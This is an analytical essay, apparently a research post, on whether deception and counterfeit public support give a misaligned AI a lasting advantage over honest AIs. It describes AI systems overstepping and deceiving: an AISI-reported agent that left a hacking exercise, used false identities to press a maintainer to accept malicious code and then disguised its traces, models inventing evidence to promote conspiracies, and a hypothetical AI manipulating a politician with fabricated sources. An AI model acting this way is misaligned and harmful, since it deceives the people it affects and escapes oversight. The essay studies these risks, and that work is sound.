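People planned the campaigns on XZ and Reddit, but in July 2026 an AI agent created false persons without being instructed to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

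In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. One account posed as another human user endorsing the change, according to passages from AISI's technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The maintainer refused. After a public challenge, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another identity. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases little more than human vigilance had prevented it.

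The plan resembles the one that got Tan into XZ, but it lacked the months of useful work. All the activity AISI reported took place between 25 and 28 July, so the agent's invented people had almost no past. That probably made it easier to refuse, though a careful maintainer might also have refused Tan's backdoor if he had noticed it.

The incident is good evidence that an agent can use deception to pursue a task when nobody has suggested it. But it doesn't show how often agents do so, because AISI saw only a few cases, most of them from one agent, and the conditions were unusual. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

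Researchers disagree about how worrying the case is. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She holds the people who set up the tests responsible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers who have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's explanation seems to cover much of this case, since human hackers deceive people too, but the agent lied to a stranger during a test of whether it could break into a simulated network.

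The agent was dishonest about its methods, but it was pursuing the goal its testers had set. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI with hidden aims of its own would spend two years building a false person.

### How much of Jia Tan was counterfeit?

Tan's work was mostly real. Collin was short of time, and Tan fixed things, answered users and took over chores that nobody else wanted. Not all of it was innocent. Schneier mentions that in 2021 Tan replaced a function in a different project with a less secure one, and nobody noticed. But if real work earned most of the trust, it is hard to say what Tan faked.

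A long run of good patches shows that a contributor is skilled, and Tan was. Collin could also reasonably take the patches as a sign that Tan cared about the project, because few people do two years of unpaid drudgery in order to do harm. By the definition used earlier, the patches were counterfeit only as a sign of goodwill. Whoever was behind Tan was able to devote two years to this. An AI system that could maintain a hundred such projects at once could do so far more easily, and a record of useful work would then be weaker evidence of its author's intentions.

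If Ens and Kumar were sockpuppets, they were entirely fake, but it is unclear how much they helped Tan. Collin had a real backlog and already mentioned a bigger role for Tan in his first reply to Ens, although the complaints had begun by then. An honest volunteer who sent the same patches might also have become co-maintainer, perhaps some months later.

So an honest contributor could have matched nearly everything Tan did to win Collin's trust, including the two years of competent work that came before the attack. But Collin would have given Tan no access had he known what Tan wanted it for.

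## What honesty forbids an AI, and how much persuasion it costs

An honest campaigner can't use sockpuppets like the ones that may have hurried Lasse Collin along. How much influence a campaigner loses by staying honest depends on what honesty rules out and how well the remaining methods work. AI developers have written rules about what honesty rules out, and researchers have begun to test how well the remaining methods work by having the same AI argue with and without permission to lie.

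### The rules developers have written

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They should be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Claude should practically never lie to or deceive anyone it deals with, including through white lies or true statements chosen to leave a false impression. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A third-party summary with the same title includes calibration among these requirements, which means sounding no more and no less certain than the evidence warrants.

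In its Model Spec, the equivalent document for ChatGPT, OpenAI also instructs its models not to mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding information that would change the user's understanding. In the 2025 version, a user can waive this rule, for example to play a bluffing game, but a company that builds a product on the model can't.

Both rules depend partly on what a model believes, which outsiders can't easily observe. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had already proposed judging AI systems by whether their statements are true, and penalising "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. A regulator could apply that standard without knowing what the system believed. The regulator would catch a made-up saving on the bus contract, but not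 a sockpuppet that makes only accurate claims about buses.

Putting these rules together, an honest AI that campaigns for the bus proposal would not:

- claim that the system saves a third of the cost when its own estimate is a tenth;
- mislead with true statements, for instance by quoting only the month in which the system ran best;
- manipulate people, for instance by frightening elderly residents about losing a route that nobody plans to cut;
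- deny being an AI to a resident who sincerely asks;
- speak as someone else, such as a neighbour or a retired engineer.

Forbidding an AI to deny that it is an AI does little to protect a town council from fake letters. Councillors can't question a letter, so an AI could sign four thousand of them with invented names and never have to deny anything. The rules against creating false impressions and against speaking as someone else do prohibit those letters.

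Manipulation is the hardest item to define, because all persuasion tries to change minds. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx suggest a test called DeliberationBench. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six AI models, found that the models had substantial influence, and compared it with how opinions had moved in four Deliberative Polls. In such a poll, a sample of citizens studies balanced material and discusses a question before answering it. If an AI moves people the way careful discussion does, its influence is easier to defend. However, the test measures where people end up, so it could miss an AI that frightened them into a view they would also have reached by thinking.

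### Letters for a client

Rules like these mostly govern what an AI itself claims is true. An AI that writes a villain's speech for a novelist isn't lying, because the novelist knows the AI isn't making the villain's claims itself. Anthropic treats persuasive writing and role-play the same way when a user has asked for them.

Suppose the backer of the bus proposal asks an AI for four thousand letters, each from a different invented resident, and says he will send them to the council. The AI doesn't deceive him, since he ordered the letters. On a strict reading, it doesn't assert anything to the council either, since he sends them. An honesty rule that covers only the AI's own assertions therefore permits the work. OpenAI's rule has a similar gap, because the councillors are not the users. Both companies do forbid customers to run covert influence campaigns with their models, but under a rule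 about harmful uses, separate from the one about the model's own honesty.

An AI that writes letters from invented residents should still count as dishonest when a client sends them, if it knows where they are going. It has produced a sign of public support, knowing that the residents don't exist and that councillors will infer that they do.

If the backer instead asks for one letter in a resident's voice, gives no reason, and later posts it under a false name, he has deceived the AI as well as the council. A single letter has many innocent uses. The AI has more reason to suspect a request for four thousand letters to the same council, each with its own name, age and street, because it is hard to think of an innocent use for them.

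A duty to prevent deception by others would require much more of the AI. It would have to ask every resident who wants help with a letter for proof of identity, or monitor how people used its drafts. This would burden the three hundred real supporters to stop one backer, who could still use a model running on his own machine, as the operators of the 2026 agent networks did. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a review of how AI might change persuasion, considers truthfulness rules, labels for AI agents, bans and legal remedies, and concludes that none would be completely effective.

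If honesty covers only an AI's own assertions, people with honest AIs could keep up with a misaligned AI by having them write false letters too. They might keep their share of influence, but the council would then receive false letters from both sides. To measure how much persuasive power an AI gives up by being honest, it makes more sense to assume the stricter rule, under which an AI doesn't knowingly fake public support for anyone.

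### What the honest versions cost

For each counterfeit there is an honest way to seek the same thing.

| Counterfeit | Nearest honest counterpart | Time | Reach | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False crowd | Recruiting real supporters | Weeks or months, against hours | Only people who agree and will act | Few may agree |
| Invented endorsement | A named expert whom anyone can contact | As long as the expert needs to examine the case | As far as the expert's name carries | The expert may say no |
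| Hidden author | The same text, with its author and interests stated | None | Some readers will ignore it | Readers may discount it |
| Impersonation | Asking the real person to speak | As long as that person takes | The same audience, if the person agrees | The person may refuse or disagree |

Recruiting real supporters is probably the most expensive part of an honest campaign. By CiviClick's disputed account of the Southern California emails, about one in 25 of the people it contacted sent a message. At that rate, a campaign would have to contact 100,000 people to get 4,000 genuine letters. Many towns have fewer adults than that, so an honest campaign there could not get 4,000 letters however much money it had.

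Finding a real endorser takes less work than inventing one, but the campaigner can't control what the endorser concludes. An engineer who examines the bus system may decide that it is a bad idea. That answer is useful to an AI that works for people, because the proposal may really be bad and the AI can then drop it. To a misaligned AI that wants a foothold in the town's systems, an honest engineer is only an obstacle, so it has more reason to invent an endorser.

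Stating who wrote a text costs no time at all. Its price is whatever influence the text loses when readers know the author.

### The same argument with and without lies

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

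The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model was free to lie, it promoted the theories about as well as it debunked them. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for a theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard the case against it. Their trust in AI also rose more, so they seem not to have felt misled.

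The accuracy instruction weakened the model that promoted conspiracies far more than the one that debunked them. The promoting model lost more than 60% of its effect, while the debunking model lost one or two points out of about twelve, a difference small enough to be chance. So in this setting, an AI arguing for the truth gave up very little persuasive power by not lying.

The promoting model was less persuasive than the standard model for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, often because it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In these conversations belief fell by 14 points on average. In the rest it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, weaker arguments account for about three-fifths of the lost persuasive power. Costello and colleagues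 give more weight to the conversations in which the model wouldn't argue for the theory.

The loss was only partial, because a model can mislead people with true statements. It can mention a suspicious detail and leave out the explanation, a practice psychologists call paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, the standard model that argued for the theories raised belief by 11.5 points. A ban on false statements would therefore remove only part of a deceiver's persuasive power. An honest AI as defined here also gives up paltering, which the accuracy instruction didn't clearly require.

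The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared newer models from four companies. Their prompts gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way. Among the three models that went along with the instruction, the one that lied least raised belief most. This is weak evidence, since there are only three models and they differ in many other ways, but it gives no sign that more lying means more persuasion. Claude's result also shows that a published rule doesn't settle how a model behaves, since Anthropic wants Claude practically never to lie to anyone, and about two in five of its claims here were false.

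Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After talking to a debunking AI, the share who would post something against the theory rose by 22 percentage points, and the share who would post something for it fell by 24. After talking to an AI that promoted the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by only 8 or 9 points for Claude and Grok, a rise that could be due to chance, and hardly at all for Gemini. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, perhaps because sharing something false can embarrass them. If so, a deceptive AI can win private belief without winning many public supporters, and so has a reason to fake public support.

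Costello and colleagues also tested corrections. After the first experiment, the AI told people that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Belief ended about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from the AI that had misled them, and few deceivers will correct their own lies. The experiments also don't show what people believed weeks later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris one moved about 2.3 points towards her. The effects were weaker a month later but still there, though the conversations seldom changed how anyone planned to vote.

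Not every experiment has found honest and dishonest arguments about equally persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading AI explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones. This is plausible where the truth is dull or complicated, because a liar can choose whichever explanation sounds best.

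Training can also increase how much persuasion an AI gives up by being honest. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a 50% gain would turn a shift of 8 points into one of 12. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

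This doesn't prove that people were persuaded by the false claims, since a model that packs more facts into each reply will seem better informed and also make more mistakes. But a developer who wants an honest AI would have to give up some of the gains in persuasion or find a way to keep them without the errors, and a developer who doesn't care about honesty would not.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

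Most people can't quickly check a conspiracy theory. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead used quiz questions with definite answers and paid people for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person with money at stake or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

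People working alone picked the right answer out of two 70% of the time. This rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Honest persuasion won over a larger share of the people it could have changed. Of every 100 people, 30 would have been wrong on their own, and honest persuasion won over 12 of them, or two in five. Deceptive persuasion won over 15 of the 70 who would have been right, or about one in five. Deception shifted accuracy by slightly more, 15 points compared with 12, because more people were right to begin with and could be misled.

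In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how often an AI could change people's answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They pooled the conversations in which the AI disagreed with a person who couldn't tell from its track record whether it was right. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 71% when it argued for a false one. People who already had the right answer may simply have been surer of it, so the study also estimated the gap at different levels of confidence. It was about 1 point for people who were only 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Almost all of this difference came from people who were both right and confident, because they were hard to persuade.

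An honest AI therefore has an advantage in argument on topics people know well, but a liar may do about as well on a ten-year bus contract, which most residents know little about. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when defending true answers and only 33% of the time when defending false ones, so AI seems to have removed some of the protection people had when liars knew too little to argue well.

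In one experiment, a good record made an AI more persuasive only when people learned the correct answers. People discussed four questions with an AI that was right every time or wrong every time, and then a fifth. When they were told the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them on the fifth question 95% of the time and the unreliable one 61%. When they weren't told the answers, the figures were 90% and 89%.

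An honest record can also make a later lie more persuasive. In another of the experiments, the AI used the fifth question to argue against a correct answer that the person held with about 95% confidence. It talked 67% of people out of that answer after four rounds of good advice with feedback, compared with 21% after four rounds of bad advice. Jia Tan's two years of useful patches worked in much the same way, with higher stakes.

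Liu and colleagues found signs that people learn even without a formal record. The rate at which quiz takers followed Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 points with each further question, while Claude's influence when it gave good advice hardly changed. After seeing through one wrong argument, they followed Claude on 60% of later questions, compared with 73% otherwise. Jones and colleagues found little learning of this kind on the final question when people got no feedback.

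### Confidence, flattery and other habits

An honest AI also gives up some wording that persuades without adding reasons. Liu and colleagues counted words such as "completely" and "totally" and found that Claude used them more than human persuaders did. This difference accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead in how often people went along. An AI that sounds no surer than its evidence warrants would sometimes have to leave those words out. Cautious words such as "maybe" and "probably" had no detectable effect on whether people went along. Calibration may therefore lower an honest AI's success rate by a point or two, although nobody varied the wording at random, and the words may have accompanied something else that persuaded people.

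Giving up flattery may reduce an AI's persuasiveness more. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, an AI that flattered a person in its first message had about two and a half times the odds of winning them over. Misleading statements that were not false were also associated with success. These too are only correlations, and people who are about to agree may be easier to flatter. But results for GPT-5, the newest model in the study, suggest that an AI can persuade people without flattery. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, against 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still won people over 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human persuaders.

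### Saying that the speaker is an AI

Disclosure is the only honest practice whose effect on an AI's influence researchers measured early. A 2019 study described in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* had pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Both did best if they kept cooperating, but either could gain briefly by betraying the other. A bot posing as a person got more cooperation from its partners than real people did. When it played openly as a bot, it got less than real people did, though its strategy would still have left both players better off. In a further test, telling players that people do better if they treat the bot as human made no difference. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded that "people just stuck to their prejudice".

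That was before most people had used a chatbot. More recent evidence suggests that recognising an AI weakens its arguments much less. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, the instructions called each persuader only "an advisor". 94% of the people who talked to the AI guessed correctly that it was one, and it still persuaded more people than the human advisors did. It persuaded 89% of the nine people who took it for a human and 69% of the others, but nine people are far too few to rely on. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in Hebrew in which AI persuaded people about as well as humans did, even though participants knew what they were talking to.

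Cooperation and argument may differ because they depend on trust in different ways. A player in the cooperation game has to guess what the bot will do next and can't check, while a person who hears an argument can weigh it whoever makes it. If an AI announces that it would support the bus proposal in any case, its endorsement should leave the resident's estimate at 30%. But suppose it then shows her the published accounts of a town that already uses the system, and such accounts are four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She should then move to about 63% despite the disclosure, because she can check the accounts herself.

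An honest AI campaigner has to disclose its interests as well as the fact that it is an AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that would have much the same effect as this disclosure. One told people that AI models can sound confident while presenting only one side, and can be instructed to persuade. A more specific version added which side this AI had been instructed to argue for. The warnings helped people resist persuasion. An honest AI that states who runs it and what they want would in effect give the specific warning at the start of each conversation, and would lose some influence by doing so.

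Economists have long asked how much a listener should discount advice from someone with a known motive. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to act as if it were higher by some amount, called the bias. The listener knows the bias, so if the adviser simply added it to the true number, the listener would subtract it. In the most informative arrangement that both would stick to, the adviser can give only a rough range. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

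Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight AI models in the adviser's position and collected nearly 40,000 messages. Most of the models reported the true number plus their bias. A listener who knew this could recover the truth exactly, so the exaggeration gained them nothing. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff, or to be honest, hardly changed what it did. Some models could name the right range when told how many ranges to use, so they seem to have been capable of a cleverer strategy that they didn't use unprompted. The listener in these tests was a statistical procedure, and people are worse at subtracting a known bias.

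The model does show why hiding an author can help persuade. Exaggeration fails when the listener knows the adviser's bias, but readers don't know a hidden author's bias. If the backer's letters come from invented residents, councillors won't discount them for the backer's bias. The model also includes a possible advantage for honesty. If the listener knew an adviser was honest, the adviser could state the exact number and have the listener act on it, which the self-interested adviser can never do. An honest AI would need some way to show that it is honest to gain this advantage.

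### Arguing a case and faking support for it

In the experiments on honest and dishonest argument, each person faced a single persuader, who offered claims and reasons. No AI posed as a hundred neighbours or impersonated the family doctor. Even Cicero, the Meta system that won an online tournament of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022 without telling its opponents it was an AI, played as a single participant. The experiments therefore measured only how well an AI can argue, and by that measure an AI with a good case loses little by being honest.

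How many people support something, and who they are, can sway others without any new argument. The councillors who open four thousand letters are also trying to learn how many residents want the AI system. If only three hundred do, better arguments addressed to the council won't change that number.

An honest AI could instead try to raise the true number by persuading residents to write. Suppose one in every four or five conversations produced a letter, which is roughly the increase in the share of people who said they would post against a conspiracy theory after a debunking conversation. Getting from three hundred letters to four thousand would then take about 17,000 conversations, which an AI could hold in a few days. But saying you would post something is easier than writing to a council, and the participants in that experiment had already agreed to talk to an AI. There would also have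 to be 17,000 residents to talk to, and they would have to answer the message and come to agree that the proposal was good.

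## The argument that deception gives a lasting advantage

An honest AI with a good case can argue nearly as well as a dishonest one, but it can't produce four thousand letters when only three hundred residents want to write. For that gap to become a lasting advantage, several other things also have to be true. The full argument has six premises:

1. Some of the influence that decides important outcomes is non-fungible, so money and computing power can't simply buy it.
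2. Counterfeits supply this influence cheaply.
3. An honest AI may not use counterfeits.
4. No honest method supplies as much of this influence at a similar cost.
5. A deceiver can keep the influence it gains, or convert it into law, money or office.
6. The honest majority does not stop the deceiver.

If all six premises hold, a misaligned AI that starts with 1% of the world's resources ends up with more than 1% of the influence, and the symmetry argument for an honest majority fails. But the premises alone don't determine the size of that share, which could be 1.1% or 60%.

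### Where the argument comes from

Most of the parts come from Christiano and from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, though neither arranges them in this way.

Byrnes argues, in response to people who expect good AIs to stop bad ones, that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have "asymmetric advantages" over a well-behaved one. By AGI he means AI that can figure things out and get things done much as adult humans can. An out-of-control AGI could steal resources, manipulate people and institutions through lies and disinformation, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also wouldn't have to coordinate many humans with different beliefs and goals. Lying is only one of these many advantages, so someone could agree with Byrnes about the list and still think that lies add little to it.

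Byrnes gives two historical examples of a small party beating a much larger one. Joseph Stalin would have lost a fight against all other Russians combined, and Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán with, by Byrnes's figure, one man for every 5,000 local people. Both used deception and propaganda, and both ended up in control. The examples show that a majority can lose if it never acts together, but it is hard to tell how much deception contributed. Cortés also had many thousands of indigenous allies with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the population.

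In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano describes a problem he calls asymmetric persuasion. It might be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", than of more complicated and subtle values. People whose values are easier to spread could then gain influence by persuading others, and people with subtler values couldn't do the same. Christiano credits Wei Dai with emphasising this problem, and thinks it matters even before anyone builds powerful AI.

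The problem with counterfeits is closer to Christiano's point about scruples than to his point about asymmetric persuasion, which doesn't require anyone to lie because the advantage comes from what the persuader believes. Some people care how they gain influence and refuse to gain it in certain ways. Christiano expects agents without such scruples to pull ahead "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". That exception is also his reply, because an honest majority that can stop a minority from cheating doesn't need to be as good at cheating.

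Christiano had suggested that an unaligned AI might get a one-time advantage by caring more about the distant future than people do, and that this wouldn't change the basic dynamics. Dai called this "too glib", because even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Likewise, the loss may be large if an AI gains influence by faking support, even if it can do so only once.

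His other doubt is that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, and one common mistake is failing to understand a rival's complicated plan. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI that follows broad requests, such as to earn money for a user and keep the business in that user's hands, rather than narrow instructions such as "start a car company". He does share a related worry, that people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. A town council that hands over its buses because of four thousand false letters would be an example.

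### Influence that money can't buy in time

The obvious objection to the claim that some influence is non-fungible is that a patient buyer can still get it, as a rich man can gain trust by funding a clinic and waiting. A side with 99% of the world's resources could fund thousands of clinics, as well as newspapers and universities. On this view, money turns into trust slowly, but in the long run the majority gets its share of both.

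The reply is that trust can come too late to affect a decision. If the council votes on the buses in three weeks, a clinic that will be trusted in 2040 is no help. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Dai listed reputations and technologies with long lead times among the resources that people may undervalue until it is too late to acquire them. Christiano thought that an AI and a user who both understood this would gather whatever their rivals were gathering. Dai responded with the example of a person playing chess against a much stronger AI. The person may know in general terms that the AI is getting better positions, but be unable to match it without letting another AI choose all the moves.

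The honest side gains little from already being trusted, because an impostor only has to pass for someone people trust until the decision is made.

This premise seems true of some decisions, but nobody has measured how many or how important they are. Most of what shapes the long-run future may depend on things that money can buy, such as factories, power stations and research. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how much is shaped by things that money can't buy.

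### Crowded arenas and rival deceivers

People faked public support long before AI could. Companies, governments and at least one college student have done it to sway regulators or voters. If it were an easy way to gain influence, we would expect people to have kept doing it until more fakes gained them little, which would leave little for a misaligned AI that started now. Rival deceivers also undercut one another. In the net neutrality docket, the industry's fake comments and the student's argued for opposite sides, and neither seems to have gained much.

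This is a good objection, and the effect it describes probably does lower the return on crude fakes such as copied form letters. The objection is weaker for fakes that used to need skilled labour. Posing as Jia Tan took someone about two years, and few people have tried anything similar because it takes so much work. An AI that could run a hundred such identities would therefore have few competitors.

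Crowding also doesn't return any influence to honest people. If two companies each submit ten thousand false letters on opposite sides, the false letters may cancel out and leave neither company ahead, but the real residents still lose influence because their three hundred letters are now only about 1.5% of the total.

Rival AIs might do more good by exposing one another. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) gives reasons they might not do this for a politician who relies on them. The AIs might collude, even if their goals differ. An AI that wanted to expose a lie might never see the conversation in which another AI told it. If two AIs did accuse each other in front of him, the politician might pick a favourite, dismiss the dispute as a glitch, or decide that AIs always disagree. He might also trust them all less, but the post suggests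 that distrustful people would work more slowly and lose out to people who kept relying on the AIs.

This scenario deliberately assumes the worst about the AIs and that nobody has taken precautions. It gives a reason to doubt that rivalry alone would protect people, but much less reason to think that rivalry would have no effect, since human rivals quite often expose one another's frauds.

### Whether the honest side should stay honest

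The premise that an honest AI may not use counterfeits is true by definition, but people can question whether the majority should want such an AI. Most people accept that police officers work undercover and armies deceive their enemies. Why shouldn't people let their AIs fake a few crowds when the alternative is losing to a misaligned AI?

One drawback is that people could no longer trust the AI on anything important, because it might be lying whenever the stakes were high enough. An undercover officer has less of this problem, because the public knows roughly whom he deceives and a court can later examine what he did.

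Copying a deceptive strategy can also destroy what people were trying to protect. If both sides send the council false letters, the side that used to be honest may keep its share of influence, but the council no longer hears the residents, which is what they wanted. In Christiano's terms, the majority has successfully stolen the strategy, but it gave up its scruples to do so, and some of its members cared more about those scruples than about their share of influence.

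People might accept both drawbacks in some emergencies, so the premise is better read as describing a drawback that people choose to accept than a fixed fact about AI.

### Honesty as an asset

Perhaps the most serious objection to the claim that no honest method supplies as much influence as deception is that a reputation for never lying is itself a kind of influence with no substitute. A deceiver apparently can't have that reputation. If the townspeople knew that an AI never lied and never sounded surer than it was, a single statement from it might influence them more than thousands of letters, and the AI would gain more from honesty than it lost by giving up counterfeits.

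They would first have to know that the AI is honest. A debate about making deals with AIs illustrates this difficulty, though there humans are the ones who might lie.

Some researchers want AI companies to offer deals to AIs that may be misaligned, such as resources in return for safe and useful work. A November 2025 post, *strategy stealing argument against ai dealmaking*, sets out an argument against such deals without fully endorsing it. In one scenario, a safety team proposes to give the AI shares in the company if a panel of judges finds, in ten years or so, that it did as it was told. A colleague asks why they should really hand over the shares, since the company controls everything the AI sees and could show it fake contracts and train it on invented records of past deals. The AI would behave the same way, and the company would keep the shares.

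The argument has four steps:

- For every honest offer there is a deceptive one that the AI can't tell apart from it.
- The AI will therefore behave identically in response to both.
- The deceptive offer costs less.
- A rational company should therefore always choose the deceptive offer.

An AI that can follow these steps will conclude that any offer it sees is probably a lie, and will behave as if it had received none. Deceptive offers then fail, and honest companies lose too, because the AI can't tell their offers from the deceptive ones.

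If a misaligned AI can make the same claims as an honest one and support them with equally convincing documents, a town's residents have no reason to trust the honest one more. If they trust both, the honest AI gains no more influence than the misaligned one. If they trust neither, the honest AI loses influence because of the other's lies.

The honest party may even have to pay extra. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that an AI needs some basic trust in the people making an offer, or they will have to offer an unreasonable amount. Suppose the listener thinks one such offer in five is genuine. A promise of £100 is then worth about £20 to the listener, and an honest party has to promise £500 to match a £100 promise that the listener fully believes. A liar can also promise £500, at no cost, because it won't pay.

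Readers of the dealmaking post disputed nearly every step of its argument. One doubted that deception is easy, because true information leaks into invented material in many ways and keeping it out may take more effort than telling the truth. The AI could also ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as having the deal brokered by an outsider whose writing style it already knows. Another reader said that in Anthropic's published tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one oddly placed "the" in an instruction about reading emails was enough to make an invented scenario look suspicious. People who invent an agreement haven't done the work of making one, so they don't know which details they are getting wrong. A councillor could exploit the same weakness by asking the made-up traffic engineer which junctions he had worked on.

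No one party controls everything the residents see, which also gives them an advantage that the AI in the story lacks. They can telephone the town that already uses the bus system, or go there. A deceiver has to fool all their sources or hope that they consult only a few. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes how an AI might come close to fooling them all. In its example, a politician's AI tells him that a longtime adviser is working against him. His chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away, a think tank's report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents write in to complain about the adviser's advice. The same AI is behind much of this, and when the politician asks for the case against the accusation, it shows him the weakest arguments it can find.

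He believes it partly because the AI has been right before. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The same scenario assumes this kind of trust has limits, since even a very persuasive AI probably couldn't convince anyone that one plus one is three.

The politician's experience shows why a good record doesn't settle whether an AI is honest. Another reader of the dealmaking post observed that a company and an AI may meet many times, and cooperation can last when neither side knows which meeting will be the last. Suppose being believed is worth £1,000 a month to an AI adviser, and each month there is a one-in-ten chance that the relationship will end for reasons unrelated to lying. Being believed is then worth £10,000 in total. If a lie would end the relationship, a purely self-interested adviser will tell the truth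 unless the lie would bring in more than £10,000.

We would therefore see a long honest record both from an honest AI and from a deceiver that hasn't yet had a lie worth telling. The reader who raised the point about repeated meetings had the same concern, since early deals are likely to be small and there may be very few big ones. A deceiver can also have a good reputation, but it can exploit it only about once. An honest AI can keep using its reputation indefinitely, which is a real advantage if there are many decisions of moderate importance, but a small one if a few decisions matter far more than the rest.

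An honest speaker might gain more if listeners had a sign of honesty that a liar couldn't produce. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* starts from the fact that people routinely lie to AIs when testing them, so an AI has good reason to doubt any offer. Lukas Finnveden had already proposed a remedy in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. A company would publicly choose a string of text and promise never to lie to an AI when that string is present. It would filter the string out of customers' messages so that nobody else could use it, and train its AIs to distrust any other string that somebody claimed was the real one. He also proposes a ban on deceiving AIs about deals, and compensation for AIs that come to harm by helping people.

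An equivalent for the townspeople would be a mark that only honest AIs could display, and someone trustworthy would have to issue and police it. No such mark exists. Until one does, the premise that honest methods can't match counterfeits is probably true when people decide in a hurry and can't check, and probably false when they deal with the same AI for years and can look up whether it was right.

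### Turning false support into something that lasts

The members of a false crowd can't vote, work or lend money, and they are useful only while others believe they are real. Critics of the fifth premise can fairly say that the influence they provide disappears when the deception ends, while a majority that owns real factories and holds real offices will still have them.

A deceptive AI doesn't have to maintain false support if it can use that support once to obtain something that lasts without it. A council that signs a ten-year contract because of four thousand false letters is bound by the contract even if everyone has forgotten the letters. Likewise, the people who tricked an Arup employee with a fake video call needed him to believe it only until he had transferred the money. False support can also turn into real support. In Granovetter's model of riots, people join once enough others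 have, so an impostor can start a riot that continues after he leaves.

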